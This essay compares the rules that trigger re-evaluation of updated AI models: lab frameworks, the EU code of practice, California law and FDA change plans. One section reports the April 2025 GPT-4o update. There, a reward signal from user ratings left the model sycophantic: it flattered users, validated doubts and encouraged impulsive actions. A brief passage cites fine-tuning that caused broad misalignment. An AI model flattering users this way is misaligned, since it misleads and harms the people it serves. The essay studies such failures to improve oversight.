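The first safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for new tests each time effective compute grew by a set multiple. The multiple was two in OpenAI's 2023 framework, four in Anthropic's 2023 policy and six in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework. A 64-fold increase would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. All three companies have since dropped these multiples.

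OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new frontier models that the company plans to release, and to agents that substantially advance what AI can do. It also applies to an existing model if a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

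OpenAI has to run some tests to find out whether an update meets that last condition, so it uses automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent updates. It follows them with more detailed studies when the results warrant it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* links this approach to the faster pace of model updates. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

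How much OpenAI publishes about a model can depend on how it classifies the model. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. By contrast, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and kept the "High" classification and its safeguards. Carrying over a cautious verdict takes less evidence than carrying over a reassuring one, because if OpenAI is wrong about Sol, it has only used safeguards that it didn't need.

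Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a process that requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. These reviews depend on who will have access to the model, so they can be required even when the weights haven't changed.

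Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model externally. A later version of the model needs another if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. As at OpenAI, someone has to run enough tests on the later version to know whether it meets either condition.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o but still released a model that was much too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

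For updates like this one, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change was to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and learns to favour those that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

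Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An evaluator therefore can't approve a combined update just by adding up the results for its parts. OpenAI did test the combined model, in four main ways:

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
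| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good test results, and it released the update.

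The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback showed that something was wrong. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, even when the metrics look good, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

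The update went through an evaluation, so a stricter trigger would not have prevented this failure. Rerunning every existing test would not have helped either if none of them measured the behaviour that changed.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety covers the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the code carries out a full risk assessment and sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets these commitments.

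The developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A serious incident or a better testing method can also require an update. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model.

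Developers must also normally send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

The code allows developers to do less when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full process with an acceptable result, although models released before the code can also qualify. The developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

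- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk. This is close to the original re-evaluation problem, because the developer uses an old verdict, a few cheap tests and a description of the change to avoid a more expensive evaluation.

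Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on the margin allowed for noise. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks. Noise makes each score slightly higher about half the time, so the chance that none is higher is about 1 in 1,000. Without a margin, almost no equally capable model would qualify. With a generous one, real increases in capability can get through. The code permits developers to disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk, but sets no numerical margin.

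Models with equal scores can also get different questions right, as Dutta and colleagues showed for compressed models. The code partly deals with this by requiring developers to consider known differences in behaviour and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. But the requirement to consider known differences doesn't cover unexpected side effects that no one has tested for.

Different rules apply when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifying company generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, that means more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold determines who has a provider's legal duties, but it is a poor guide to whether the modified model needs testing. Betley and colleagues caused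 broad misalignment by training on 6,000 examples, which takes far less computing power than the threshold.

### Substantial modification in the EU and California

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a **substantial modification**, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

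If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The provider therefore has a reason to decide early how the system may change. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, as the law sets no numerical limit for a substantial modification.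 OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit both this law and the EU code.

This lets developers choose a measure that suits their systems, but the one they choose may be lenient. Outsiders can still compare a company's decisions with its published criteria.

### Medical devices: approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that diagnoses or treats patients. Manufacturers normally need a new review for a change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. For the most common type of application, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. That is a long delay for a company that wants to retrain its software monthly.

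Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a **predetermined change control plan** together with a medical device. According to the agency's guidance, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

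Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner and require each new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a set of fresh scans, with no more false alarms than before. A new version can go into use without a new application only if it meets all the plan's requirements. Adding tumour detection would need a new application because the plan doesn't cover it.

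The FDA reviews the class of updates and their tests once, but the manufacturer still runs the tests for every update. This mainly reduces regulatory review and waiting time. The approach works best when the manufacturer can describe both the change and a good result precisely. A stroke detector has one main task and a measurable error rate, but an update to a general chatbot can affect behaviour that nobody thought to put in the plan.

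A plan can limit the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated by setting fixed minimum results and requiring new test data each time.

### The triggers compared

| Rule | What is measured | Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Effective compute; months of improvements | Fourfold; six months | Comprehensive assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
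| Anthropic, July 2026 | Time; capability or risk | Three to six months; "significantly" greater | Risk Report; analysis of one model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability; conditions of use | Judgement, guided by automated tests | Capability tests and review of safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New capabilities; performance | "Meaningful" or "material" | Risk assessment | The company |
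| EU Code of Practice | Changes that affect the case for safety; time | Material effect; usually six months for top models | Full risk assessment or updated Model Report | Developer, with AI Office oversight |
| EU high-risk systems | Unplanned changes | Effect on compliance, or a new purpose | Conformity assessment | Provider, with an outside body in some cases |
| California | Modification of a frontier model | "Substantial", under the developer's criteria | Public report | Developer |
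| FDA change plans | Whether a change fits the approved plan | Limits set in the plan | Tests set in the plan | FDA approves the plan; manufacturer applies it |

### Speed against sensitivity

The best argument for simple triggers is that thorough assessments can take longer than the time between updates. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment, while OpenAI's two updates to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 came 22 days apart. At that pace, a team that spent 30 days assessing each update would fall eight days further behind each time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI, under commercial pressure to move quickly, had cut safety testing from months to days.

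Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits that, in the policy's first year, one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Some other evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company extended the interval to six months in 2024, partly because the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over better ones.

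Some updates are too urgent to delay for a full evaluation. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's deployment context when it edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, but requiring weeks of tests first would have left the sycophantic version in use for longer.

Fixed limits are also easier to check than words like "significant". It is easy to establish whether six months have passed, but readers of Anthropic's policy still disagreed about Mythos after studying its published risk analysis.

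The argument against relying on compute and dates is that neither tracks behaviour. Anthropic's brevity instruction used no training compute. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same data with very different results, and no single compute limit would separate those models.

Capability-based triggers fail differently, because they mainly detect improvements. GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors after its October 29 update, and GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update. A model can change in either way without becoming more capable. These triggers make sense for bioweapons, where a more capable model is more dangerous, but they can miss changes in honesty, reliability and other ordinary behaviour.

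Even increases in capability are becoming harder to detect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If two models both score close to 100%, a rule that requires a new evaluation when their scores differ by a set amount may never apply, even if the newer model is much better at harder tasks.

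Developers can avoid some of these problems with a two-stage rule, running a small set of tests after every update and a full evaluation if the results look worrying. OpenAI's automated evaluations work roughly this way, and the EU code calls for lighter tests at set points during a model's life. Developers could also compare the old and new versions on the same everyday conversations, and run a full evaluation whenever the new version does noticeably worse. They would need to include conversations in which a user is wrong, angry or about to make a bad decision, because the GPT-4o update did the most harm in those.
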